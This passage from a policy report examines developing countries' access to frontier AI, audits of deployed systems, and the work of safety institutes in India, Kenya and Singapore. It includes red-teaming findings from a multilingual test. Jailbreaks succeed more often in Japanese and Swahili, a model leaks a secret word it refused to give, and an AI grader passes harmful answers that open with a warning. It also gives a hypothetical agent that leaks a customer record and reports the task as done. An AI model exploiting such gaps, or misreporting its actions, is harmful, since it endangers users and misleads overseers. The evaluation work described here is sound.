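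The episode supports the sceptic on who controls access. Gupta cites industry estimates that India is Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, but this did not get India Mythos 5 any sooner. The episode also weakens the sceptic's claim about expertise. Britain probably has the most experienced public testing body outside the United States, which had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. Yet the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for Britain, and Chatham House counts foreign safety institutes among those the order shut out. In June 2026, legal authority over the company mattered more than skill at testing its models. A developing country with an institute as good as Britain's would have gained useful knowledge from building it, but the institute would have lost access on the same afternoon as Britain's.

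### Access among allies

In late August the interior and security ministers of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, met in Sydney. Their communiqué (Australian Department of Home Affairs, *Five Country Ministerial 2026*, 2026) commits them to work with industry on security and public safety, "including enabling timely access to frontier models". The ministers also discussed which model characteristics might call for extra government scrutiny.

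This is not a guarantee, since the communiqué sets no deadline, doesn't mention the June order and places no duty on any company. It also doesn't exclude cooperation with anyone else. But it gives four American allies a place to raise the subject with Washington, and it has the five governments comparing ideas about which models are dangerous before a wider group meets. No developing country takes part. Kenya and Singapore belong to the International Network along with four of the five, but the communiqué doesn't mention the Network, and membership gives no evident right to see a model early.

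Countries outside the alliance can try to negotiate their own arrangements. *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026) argued for a "trusted corridor" between India and the United States a month before the shutdown. An Indian lawyer quoted by Gupta wants India to get the same treatment as allies, or at least a framework with published criteria. India has the market and the strategic importance to ask for this, but Ghana or Bolivia would have much less to offer in return. A separate Indian deal would also remove the developing country with the strongest case from any joint campaign for wider access.

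Britain has offered another route. Its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said in April that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work and that Britain would cooperate with other "middle powers", according to ARY News. AISI can mainly share its methods, because it would need the consent of the companies, and perhaps of the US government, to share the models.

### Cheaper models and open models

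One reply to the sceptic is that matching a given level of capability requires less compute over time. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights. Smaller models need fewer chips, so a university in Nairobi or Dhaka can run and study systems that would have been out of its reach a year or two earlier.

The cost of reaching any fixed level of AI capability is falling, which helps countries study known dangers more than new ones, because the cost of staying at the frontier is rising. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of the leading training run would rise from $1.1 billion in 2026 to $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. A country that waits for a capability to become affordable will study it after others have named it, chosen how to measure it and decided how much of it to tolerate.

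Open models are a better reply because using them doesn't require permission. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can test it with the safeguards removed, repeat the test on the same model a year later, and publish the results without asking the company. No government can switch off a copy that is already on a local server. Gupta reports that Indian companies responded to the June order by looking more closely at open Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they can run on machines in India.

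But testers get an open model when everyone else does, including people who want to misuse it. If they find that it gives real help with a biological weapon, its developer can't recall the copies. Open models also trail the best closed ones. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the gap in late 2025 was about three months for some capabilities and more than six months overall. They expect security agencies to press developers to stop releasing weights once open models approach dangerous thresholds. Outsiders would then be unable to examine the most dangerous models.

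### Pooling chips and the bridge-power proposal

Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026) records a panel at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 where Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House suggested that countries with few resources might pool their computing power. Pooling would require them to agree on some common rules, and she thought it could help them withstand the race between the United States and China. The president of NASSCOM, India's software industry association, favoured shared clusters and credits from the big cloud companies.

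Shared machines would be enough to test open models and train small ones in local languages. But if the chips came from Nvidia, the members would still depend on American decisions, since the US government can require a licence for the sale. Renting computing power abroad may not remain a way around this, because TechRepublic reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to chips used remotely through the cloud. India's idle GPUs suggest that a regional cluster would need a budget for researchers as well as hardware.

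The most ambitious proposal for pooling comes from Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and K. VijayRaghavan, a former principal scientific adviser to the Indian government. They propose that "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources that cannot reach the frontier alone, build frontier models together. These countries now choose between depending on American or Chinese models and holding back while their economies and armed forces fall behind.

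They argue that each country can pay to run the model for its own users, since that cost grows with the number of users. Training costs the same whether one country uses the model or twenty do, so members can each pay less by sharing it. Members would also share data and the cost of expert labeling, and would try to bring researchers home. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This figure is less encouraging than it looks because it includes people who left for California years ago and may not want to return.

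The shortage of chips is a harder objection to answer. The authors' own figures for October 2025 give the United States the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s and the other six G7 countries 79,000 together, about 7% as much. Their case relies on expansion, above all on five planned European sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Hatz, one of the 29, and Andersson Lipcsey are more cautious. They put Europe's operational AI compute at roughly a tenth of America's and expect a large gap to remain through 2030. Distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries work on one model, would let members combine their chips, but nobody has yet demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models.

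Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey do see a safety benefit in joint projects. A country that only has access to someone else's model has no control over how its developer trains it, while a partner in a joint project could help decide what behaviour to reward, how to test the model and how fast to proceed. They admit that such a partnership would not automatically favour safety. It would also be under pressure to catch up, which is a reason to cut testing short.

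It is unclear how many developing countries could join. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey imagine a small group at first, in which each member contributes something different, and suggest that Sweden might bring low-carbon electricity and research talent. India could plausibly offer engineers, data and some chips. A poorer country might have spare power or expert speakers of languages that the model would otherwise handle badly, but it would have to bargain for a vote in exchange. If it got only the right to use the finished model, it would have a third foreign supplier to choose from but no more say over testing than it has now.

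## The case that development should come before frontier safety

Supporters and sceptics of Global South leadership mostly agree that influence over frontier models is worth having. Many governments in developing countries worry instead that their people will get very little out of AI. A country with unreliable electricity and few programmers may have more urgent work than testing whether an American AI model can help someone build a weapon. Some scholars also argue that "safety" needs a new definition, because the one most safety institutes use excludes the harm AI already does in poorer countries.

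### What the G77 asked for

In July 2026 a Uruguayan delegate spoke for the Group of 77 (2026) at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The bloc called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and proposed four areas for future work:

- permanent support for capacity-building, meaning stronger universities, research centres and regulators as well as training, along with technology transfer
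- voluntary funding to pay for it
- a Dialogue that arranges partnerships and technical help as well as discussion
- closer coordination among UN bodies, so that the Scientific Panel's evidence leads to practical support.

The bloc gave safety three sentences near the end. It recognised the importance of "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI, listed principles such as human oversight and safeguards against bias, and said countries needed "concrete support" to put them into practice. It didn't mention frontier models, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. It wanted to judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships, which could happen without any model becoming safer.

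The members may still care about frontier risks. A joint statement has to suit China, Singapore and some of the world's poorest countries, so it tends to leave out whatever they disagree about. The bloc's list of institutions to strengthen also includes regulators, which could spend the money on testing. The South Centre, a think tank, opened its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) with almost the same line about development, but went on to ask for a real part in setting "safety approaches and evaluation frameworks" and for institutions in developing countries that can test and verify AI systems. Countries can therefore put development first and still ask for safety work.

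### Five governments at the UN

Bangladesh's foreign minister said 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that September, whereas five had done so four years earlier, according to a Reuters report published by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Finland and Norway had just called for frontier models to be tested before release, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke at the Security Council.

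Nigeria's address got attention for one line, Vice-President Kashim Shettima's "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He compared AI to a knife that can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) describes this as pushing back against a "risk-first approach". The full address is milder than that (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). Shettima didn't mention regulation or frontier models, and he attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust "among us".

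The knife comparison covers misuse but leaves out malfunction and loss of control, since a knife does nothing on its own. Elsewhere in the address, Shettima warned that terrorists and cyberattackers exploit the gaps between countries' responses, and that no nation can fully protect itself from dangers abroad. This is close to the weakest-link argument for including everyone in frontier safety. He also rejected a "false choice" between development and climate action, though he didn't extend the point to AI, as he could have.

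Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to regulation itself. He promised not to "regulate preemptively" and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies that operate with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Jahangir and Hendrix took the English wording from a machine transcript, but CNN Chile's *Milei promete ante la ONU poca regulación y beneficios fiscales* (2026) reports the same promises in Spanish. Milei wants Argentina to be the most competitive place in the world to develop AI, whereas the G77 asked for public money and stronger regulators. Depending on how the law defines it, limited liability could make AI less safe in both the narrow and the broad sense, because a company that pays for only part of the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it.

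India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models and deciding how to use them. A country could use this right to adopt strict or lax rules, but a government that reserves this right may be slow to accept an international limit on what it can train.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier model development, "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that a safety agenda could become a strategy of "technological exclusion" if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held the others back. Yet Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) also reports that he wanted humans to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. He said the risks of uncontrolled AI would fall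 on everyone, so "a handful of companies or capitals" should not decide how to manage them.

The Democratic Republic of Congo made a similar complaint. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries could not be "mere users" of other people's technology and should not simply receive standards they had not adequately helped to create. Jahangir and Hendrix report that the prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed fund for capacity-building and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt.

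Argentina's government was the only one of the five to argue against having any rules. An agreement to slow frontier development might satisfy Pakistan and Congo if it gave developing countries a vote and protected their access to existing models, but it would be unlikely to satisfy Milei.

### Vijayakumar's four concerns

*AI Ethics for the Global South* (Vijayakumar, 2024), a paper for the New Delhi think tank RIS, sorts developing countries' worries about AI into four groups. Extractivism is the fear that companies will take data, minerals and cheap labour from poorer countries and leave them with the environmental and social harm. Exclusion is the fear that AI will widen gaps within and between countries, for example by automating the call-centre jobs that rich countries once outsourced. Ethnocentrism is the habit of treating European and North American values as universal and ignoring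 other traditions, such as ubuntu, an African ethic of humanity towards others. The worry about enforcement is that voluntary principles give governments almost no way to hold foreign companies to account.

None of the four is about severe harm from a frontier model. Vijayakumar drew them from academic writing and then compared the national AI policies of countries including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, India and Malaysia. Inclusivity was the most prominent principle the policies shared. Most used the phrase "responsible AI", while American officials spoke of "safe and secure" AI.

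She did foresee one frontier problem, writing that developing countries might worry that a breakthrough in a rich country would lead to "technology denial regimes". Scholars use this term for export-control groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they accuse of keeping technology with both civilian and military uses from rising powers. The fear looks more reasonable now than it did in 2024, because the US government has temporarily cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models and has required licences for chips bound for Malaysia and Brazil.

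The four concerns don't amount to a case for lighter regulation, because worries about enforcement are a reason for stronger law. Vijayakumar suggests that India work towards a binding agreement with standards for developing safe and responsible AI. The concerns also don't represent a fixed Southern position. The Argentine policy she reviewed emphasised workers' rights, whereas Milei went to the UN to offer companies limited liability.

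Her conclusion that developing countries should unite behind an India-led "development-centric model" has less support. Much of her evidence is the spread of India Stack, a set of open-source tools for services such as digital identity and payments. Several governments have signed agreements to use it. This shows that India can export technology it first built and ran at home, but India has no comparable record in frontier testing.

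### Deployed systems that nobody audits

For *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) searched for published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than 20 from the past ten years. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

The two authors argue that the new safety institutes won't close this gap, because governments designed them to look for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control in frontier models. "The institutions built to govern AI's future have no tools for AI's present," they write. Institutes in rich countries have the same limitation, but those countries also have other bodies that examine deployed systems, which most developing countries lack.

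Their best example is a system that scored 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country, so that local offices could find those at risk. Eticas, the authors' organisation, audited it in 2019 and 2020. The reported performance figure was 0.94, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It is the chance that the model ranks a random child whom the authorities later separated from their family above a random child whom they did not. But separation is rare, at about 3 children in 1,000, and at the score that triggered an alert the model caught only 73% of them. If alerts go to the 5% of children with the highest scores, the results for 100,000 children look roughly like this:

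| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about one alert in 23 concerns a child whom the authorities later separate, and 81 such children get no alert. A caseworker who hears "94% accurate" would expect far fewer false alerts and missed children.

The choice of target was a deeper problem. The developers tried five possible measures and chose separation because the model could predict it best, although many children suffer serious abuse without entering a separation programme. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its training data included no one that age. Its scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, so they partly measured poverty. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it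 never published it.

Eticas audited Robot Laura, a system that predicts when patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. Among patients aged 18 to 39, about 68% of its high-risk predictions for men were correct, but only 39% of those for women. It was also more likely to miss women in that age group who were in danger than men. The audit used 2,874 records from one hospital, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

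These audits needed access to records and fairly ordinary statistics, not a frontier model or a large cluster of chips. But the sample is small and comes mostly from the authors' own practice, and Eticas would benefit if funders paid for more audits. The claim about safety institutes is also slightly too broad, since Singapore's institute has written about testing whole systems, although a paper on how to test a system does not help a child whom a particular system has overlooked.

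Galdon Clavell and Magaard think the shortage comes from a lack of funding, and that people would learn to audit if someone paid them to. Brazil's AI plan sets aside less than 0.5% of its funding for oversight and governance, at most about $21 million. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and donors to make independent evaluation a condition of their funding. This could work faster than waiting for new laws. But lenders and donors, many of them based in rich countries, would then decide what to examine, so AI could become safer in developing countries without those countries gaining more say.

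### Whether broad safety dilutes narrow safety

If AI safety includes jobs, bias, energy use and internet access, a government can claim progress on safety because it ran a training course, even if nobody has tested a frontier model. This danger is greatest in negotiations, where time and space are limited. A declaration on ten subjects may give each one a single non-binding sentence, and the G77's wording could leave frontier safety with roughly that.

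In a rich country, the biologist who tests a model's knowledge of viruses would not otherwise be auditing welfare software. A poorer country may have only a few dozen people who can do either job, so each frontier test could well mean one fewer audit. Narrow safety can therefore crowd out broad safety too, which is Galdon Clavell and Magaard's complaint about the institutes.

Separate promises would help more than a fight over the word "safety". One article of an agreement could require tests of frontier models before release, and another could require audits of systems used to decide who gets welfare or medical care. Governments could then see which promise had not been kept.

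Frontier testers can also learn from the mistakes that audits uncover. The child-welfare developers chose a target because it was easy to predict. Someone testing a frontier model might likewise use multiple-choice biology questions because they are easy to mark, when the real danger is that the model will patiently help someone with laboratory work.

### Who could absorb a disaster

Poorer countries would probably suffer more if a frontier model caused a disaster. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, a country with few doctors and little money would struggle to contain it. Nigeria said in its address that many developing countries spend heavily on debt at the expense of healthcare. Cyberattacks are a partial exception, because a country that still uses cash and paper records has less for hackers to break. Development programmes that move payments and health records online gradually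 remove that protection.

A poor country has a strong reason to want frontier risks reduced, but not necessarily to pay for frontier tests itself, since its tests may change very little. Its money might do more good spent on disease surveillance and backup systems for hospitals and banks, which are also development spending. It can also support strict rules at the UN, which takes little more than a diplomat's time.

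It is harder to say what slower frontier development would cost. Dunya News cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could make sub-Saharan Africa's economy about 4% larger over the next decade under the right conditions. Spread evenly, that is about 0.4% a year, so a one-year pause would have a modest cost even if it delayed all of the gains. The World Bank says AI could bring a century's worth of development in a decade, which would make any delay expensive. But countries must first close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills, according to the Bank, and they could continue that work during a pause.

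Most of the loss would therefore come from restrictions on existing models. A farmer in Malawi who gets advice from a chatbot loses little if next year's model arrives late, but a lot if the current one disappears. This is why Dar's distinction between pacing and gatekeeping is useful. Governments could write it into an agreement by combining limits on new training runs with guaranteed access to models that have passed their tests.

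### One institute for both jobs

A single institute could test frontier models and audit deployed systems, but the two jobs require different powers. The institute needs a company's consent to test a closed model before release, and may have to keep the results secret. Auditing a welfare system requires a legal right to see a ministry's records, enough independence to criticise the ministry, and preferably a duty to publish. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how Amnesty International tried to audit a government system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access. An institute inside the ministry that promotes AI might have access but still find it awkward to publish.

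The staff needed for development work and for frontier safety could overlap more than the powers needed. Eticas assessed a platform that uses a language model to advise farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The platform's team had worked hard to check the accuracy of the advice, but it had no plan for responding to AI incidents and no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text that a model reads. A tester who learned to attack that platform could use many of the same skills to test a more powerful model.

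A small institute would do well to start by testing its own government's AI systems, because a government can order its ministries to open their records but cannot order a foreign company to share an unreleased model. The work would train testers and produce results that local people care about. The institute could then test popular models in local languages. Testing whether models can help with biological weapons would still require specialists and security that few developing countries could pay for alone.

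## What safety institutes outside the main AI powers have produced

A small institute could plausibly test popular models in local languages, and a few have now tried. India, Kenya, Singapore and Brazil have no company that builds frontier models, and they have done very different amounts of safety work. Singapore has run international tests, and Kenya has worked on them. India has mainly funded outside research, and Brazil has no institute.

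### India: announced but not yet constituted

In December 2024 an opposition MP asked India's IT ministry (MeitY) whether its planned AI safety institute would advise rather than regulate. MeitY's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), covers India's AI skills, chips and fellowships at length. It says only that the government had consulted people about the institute's scope and how it would operate.

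The Indian government announced the institute at the end of January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the IndiaAI Mission would incubate it on a hub-and-spoke model, with universities and companies joining a central hub and taking on projects. The institute is therefore based on a spending programme, not an act of Parliament.

Official accounts since then are hard to reconcile. In March 2026, Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology published a reply in which the ministry said India had launched the institute and was still evaluating proposals from possible partners. Details in the reply suggest that the ministry wrote it in mid-2025. Also in March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as already working. But in October 2026 the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said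 he expected to add projects after the institute's "formal constitution", according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). A Hindustan Times opinion piece that month was headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

The Mission chose eight research projects in its first round, including one at IIT Jodhpur on machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data, and one on an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms. In the second round it chose five from more than 400 proposals, the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced in October 2025. With that many proposals, India is probably not short of people who want to do this work. Shrivastava also gave a total of 13 projects a year later, so the Mission seems to have added none in between.

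Results that anyone abroad could use are harder to find. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, told Business Standard that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". The institute's legal position could still change. On 8 October the IT minister promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, but by 6 December the ministry had delayed it because of developments in advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

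### Kenya: a member with a small published record

Kenya, unlike India, belongs to the International Network, but it is less clear what its institute consists of. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint test by Network members, which it describes as safety institutes and "government mandated offices". It credits a chapter on Swahili to "Kenya AISI", which could be either kind of body. Its list of 46 contributors seems to be grouped by country, with four names that appear to be listed for Kenya, the same number as for Britain. The Swahili chapter is the clearest published result of Kenya's membership.

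### Singapore: an existing centre with a new job

Singapore's institute is the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, according to Mohanty and Bharadwaj. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes a pilot test that it ran for the Network with the American and British institutes in October and November 2024. The three teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on questions in mathematics, reading and general knowledge, the last in fourteen languages. They knew that some of the questions had become too easy to tell strong models apart, but they wanted to learn how to run a test jointly, so they met every week and recorded each team's choices.

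That winter Singapore's media and technology regulator also ran a red-teaming challenge, in which participants tried to provoke bad behaviour from AI models. More than 350 people in nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*. Singapore later co-led the Network's testing work, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

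### Brazil: powers without an institute

Brazil is not in the Network. Its nearest equivalent to an institute is its data protection authority, ANPD, which has a different job and much stronger powers. In July 2024 ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, which an institute that relies on companies' consent could not have done. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object. In December 2024 the Senate passed an AI bill under which ANPD would coordinate a national system of AI regulators, and sent it to the lower house.

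ANPD passed the hardest of the four tests of a leading voice by changing what a large company did. But the dispute was about privacy, and the order produced no method for finding out whether a model is dangerous.

### The ten-language test

Singapore's largest piece of work for other institutes is the early 2025 test that Vij and colleagues describe in their January 2026 paper. Singapore led the test with Japan and the United Kingdom, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

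The institutes started with 699 prompts in English. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Another 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. People and software translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, and native speakers checked the results. Some languages got only part of the set.

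Singapore then ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not help anyone do harm. People from the institutes then graded the answers in the languages they had taken on, and their grades took precedence over the third model's.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but Vij and colleagues do not say which model was which. Every language came within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. The weakest results were on jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, though, English did about 8% worse than the best other language for one model and 14% worse for the other.

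The test's categories don't include biological weapons or loss of control, so it covers ordinary crime better than the severe harms that most worry testers of frontier models. It also used only two models, and most languages had one run and few graders, so the averages are a rough guide.

The results on the AI judge may be more useful than the averages, because a developer that wants to test a model in fifty languages will be tempted to let another model do the grading. The judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The chapter on Japanese breaks down 400 answers from each model:

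| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers graded | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Of those, caught by the AI judge | 41 | 11 |
| Of those, missed by the AI judge | 40 | 19 |

The judge never rejected an answer that people had accepted, but it missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable ones. A developer relying on it would have thought about 6.5% of the answers were unacceptable, when about 14% were. Across the languages, the judge and the human graders usually disagreed because a model opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. The Japanese team adds that graders could see the judge's verdict as they worked, which may have made them agree with it more often.

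### What Kenya added

Kenya's team graded the Swahili answers and explained what had gone wrong. Some answers mixed Swahili with English or were entirely in English. In one case, a model refused to reveal a secret word but included it in the same answer. In another, someone asked what to do about a hacked online tax account, and the model gave instructions for viewing the account's transactions. The judge also made mistakes, such as marking an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not being a refusal.

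A developer could act on these examples, and finding them required Swahili speakers. But the chapter gives no counts, so readers can't tell how often the secret word was revealed. Singapore ran the Swahili prompts, while Japan and Australia also ran tests of their own. Kenya's role was closer to expert grader than designer, which is a reasonable start for a new team but doesn't yet make it a source of methods.

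India's institute also missed the Network's tests of models in Telugu, an official language of India that tens of millions of people there speak. The institute could have supplied graders who knew how people in Hyderabad use chatbots.

### From chatbots to agents

Later in 2025 the Network ran a joint test of AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Britain led on cybersecurity, and Kenya again took part. As in the 2024 pilot, the institutes were more interested in how to run such a test than in ranking the models.

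Agents are harder to grade because a polite final message can hide a bad action. Suppose an agent looks up a customer's record, emails it to a stranger and then reports that it has finished the task. A grader who reads only the report will pass it. Graders therefore have to check every step, including the commands the agent sent to other programs. When an agent fails to complete a harmful task, they also have to decide whether safeguards or incompetence stopped it, since an agent that fails to commit fraud only because it can't fill in a form isn't safe.

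### Why a refusal may not survive translation

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with good answers, mostly in English and a few other widely used languages. The model will refuse the same request in Telugu only if it connects that request with the English ones from training. The refusal usually carries over if the model was trained on plenty of Telugu text, because it then represents the two requests in much the same way. A model trained on little Telugu may process the request well enough to answer it but not well enough to treat it as dangerous.

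A model's very weak skills in a language provide some protection, because nonsensical answers don't help criminals. In the joint test, someone asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was another person's parent. The model replied in garbled Telugu that he was a film star, then switched to English and discussed where Reese Witherspoon was born. The danger is probably greatest when a model's Telugu is good enough to be useful but it doesn't yet reliably refuse harmful requests in Telugu. A model that improves in a language could therefore become less safe for a while.

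Mandarin and Japanese also trailed English, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation. The Japanese team found that attempts to jailbreak one model succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. Jailbreaks often depend on wording, and developers may have seen and blocked more of the English ones. Vij and colleagues also warn that translated prompts kept English names and references to Japanese celebrities, so part of the difference between languages may come from odd prompts.

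### A lasting advantage or a temporary gap

Developers have good reason to fix safety gaps in the larger languages themselves, since the hundreds of millions of people who speak Hindi or Indonesian are potential customers. Developers can hire speakers, translate their safety training and test the result. Both models in the joint test were available by 2024, so the exact gaps measured are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

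Speaking the language is also a weaker advantage than it looks. Canada's institute wrote the Cantonese chapter because Canada has many Cantonese speakers. A company in California or any rich country with a large immigrant population can do the same.

Canada's team had a different problem. It translated the prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some of the prompts no longer tested misuse. Local knowledge of this kind is harder to obtain than translation. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records a medical example that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave at the New Delhi summit. The local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss an emergency. A translator working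 from a list of prompts might not notice the mistake, which a nurse in Malawi would spot at once.

The smallest languages will probably stay neglected the longest. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, said at the same event that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that her organisation works on 50. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft said the difficulty was extending careful, community-led testing to thousands of languages and repeating it, because one round of tests soon goes out of date.

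An institute that only translates English tests will lose its advantage as developers catch up. Knowing which scams are common in Nairobi, what Kenyan law allows and how clinics use a chatbot gives an institute a more lasting advantage. It can also publish bad results that a company would rather keep private. But it has to repeat the work for each new generation of models, and a single chapter won't sustain its reputation for long.

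### Singapore's exchanges and the Global South network

Singapore has also tried to influence what researchers work on. In 2025, its first International Scientific Exchange for AI Safety brought together more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to MDDI, and led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The Consensus sorts research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. Singapore planned the 2026 exchange around agents and the security problems they create.

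A small state with no frontier developer got researchers to agree on the Consensus, which counts as setting an agenda, at least among scientists. The Consensus covers narrow safety. It doesn't oblige any company or funder to pay for the research, and many of the problems it lists would have been on such a list anyway.

The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, takes a broader view of safety and was founded by research and civil society organisations rather than governments. The Global Center on AI Governance, one of the founders, lists the others as Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, ITS Rio and International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, founder of Digital Futures Lab, said many developing countries were unlikely to have their own institutes soon, and that local organisations could find risks that laboratory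 tests miss.

She announced five projects for the following year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to improve the reporting of incidents
- guidelines for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- tests of whether language models meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32*, the network added a plan in May for a Global South AI Safety Report on how people build, use and maintain AI systems and what goes wrong. So far these are only announcements, and the benchmarks will matter most if outsiders can run them. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras worried that the several AI safety networks starting at once might compete. Proposals for an African institute and a Southeast Asian network make competition more likely, because they would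 need many of the same specialists and donors.

### Who has used these methods

Other governments' institutes have used Singapore's methods. In the multilingual test, its partners graded answers with an annotation guide that Singapore wrote, and Japan and Australia repeated tests with nearly the same set-up. Singapore put the prompts and metrics into Moonshot, a free testing toolkit, so others can rerun the test.

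That is enough to reject the strong version of the sceptic's claim, though Singapore is a rich country and didn't invent everything it supplied. Meta and MLCommons, an industry consortium, wrote 651 of the 699 English prompts, and Japan's National Institute of Informatics produced the other 48. Singapore assembled the tests, ran them and got nine teams to grade in a similar way. Along the way, the institutes also added a "not applicable" label for answers that didn't fit the original choices.

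There is much less evidence that companies have responded. Vij and colleagues offer lessons for developers but don't name any developer that has adopted them. They also don't identify which model did worse, so a customer can't use the results to choose between the two. It would be better evidence if a company published its Swahili results before a release or fixed a fault that Kenya's team had found.

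At the New Delhi summit, India's team obtained promises from companies to work on multilingual benchmarks and share data on how people use AI. No safety institute's results appear to have prompted these promises. Abhishek Singh, who led the IndiaAI Mission, hoped the new Global South network would help the companies keep them.

Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said at the launch that companies faced "no penalty of not being safe". Aneja proposed government purchasing as a remedy. A health ministry could refuse to buy a chatbot that fails a test in its patients' languages, which would give the company a commercial reason to care about the result. The ministry would need a test it trusted, which a small institute could supply without access to an unreleased model.

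## What India gained by hosting the 2026 AI summit

The host of an AI summit can ask the largest companies for promises that a small institute could not get. India had that chance as host of the AI Impact Summit, which opened in New Delhi on 16 February 2026. Its prime minister, Narendra Modi, had co-chaired the Paris summit a year earlier and offered to hold the next one. Estimates of attendance range from about 300,000 (Rai, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*) to about 600,000 (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026, *For People, Planet, and Progress*).

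India can clearly draw a crowd. Observers disagree about whether bringing so many people together changed what governments and companies expect of one another.

### How "impact" replaced "safety"

India focused the summit on how existing AI could help in clinics, on farms and in schools, whereas earlier summits had mostly focused on how to build and govern frontier models safely. It organised the event around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups, including one called "Safe and Trusted AI".

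The shift had begun before New Delhi. Singh and colleagues at the think tank Carnegie India counted references to AI safety in each summit's main text and found that the number fell by more than half at the Paris summit.

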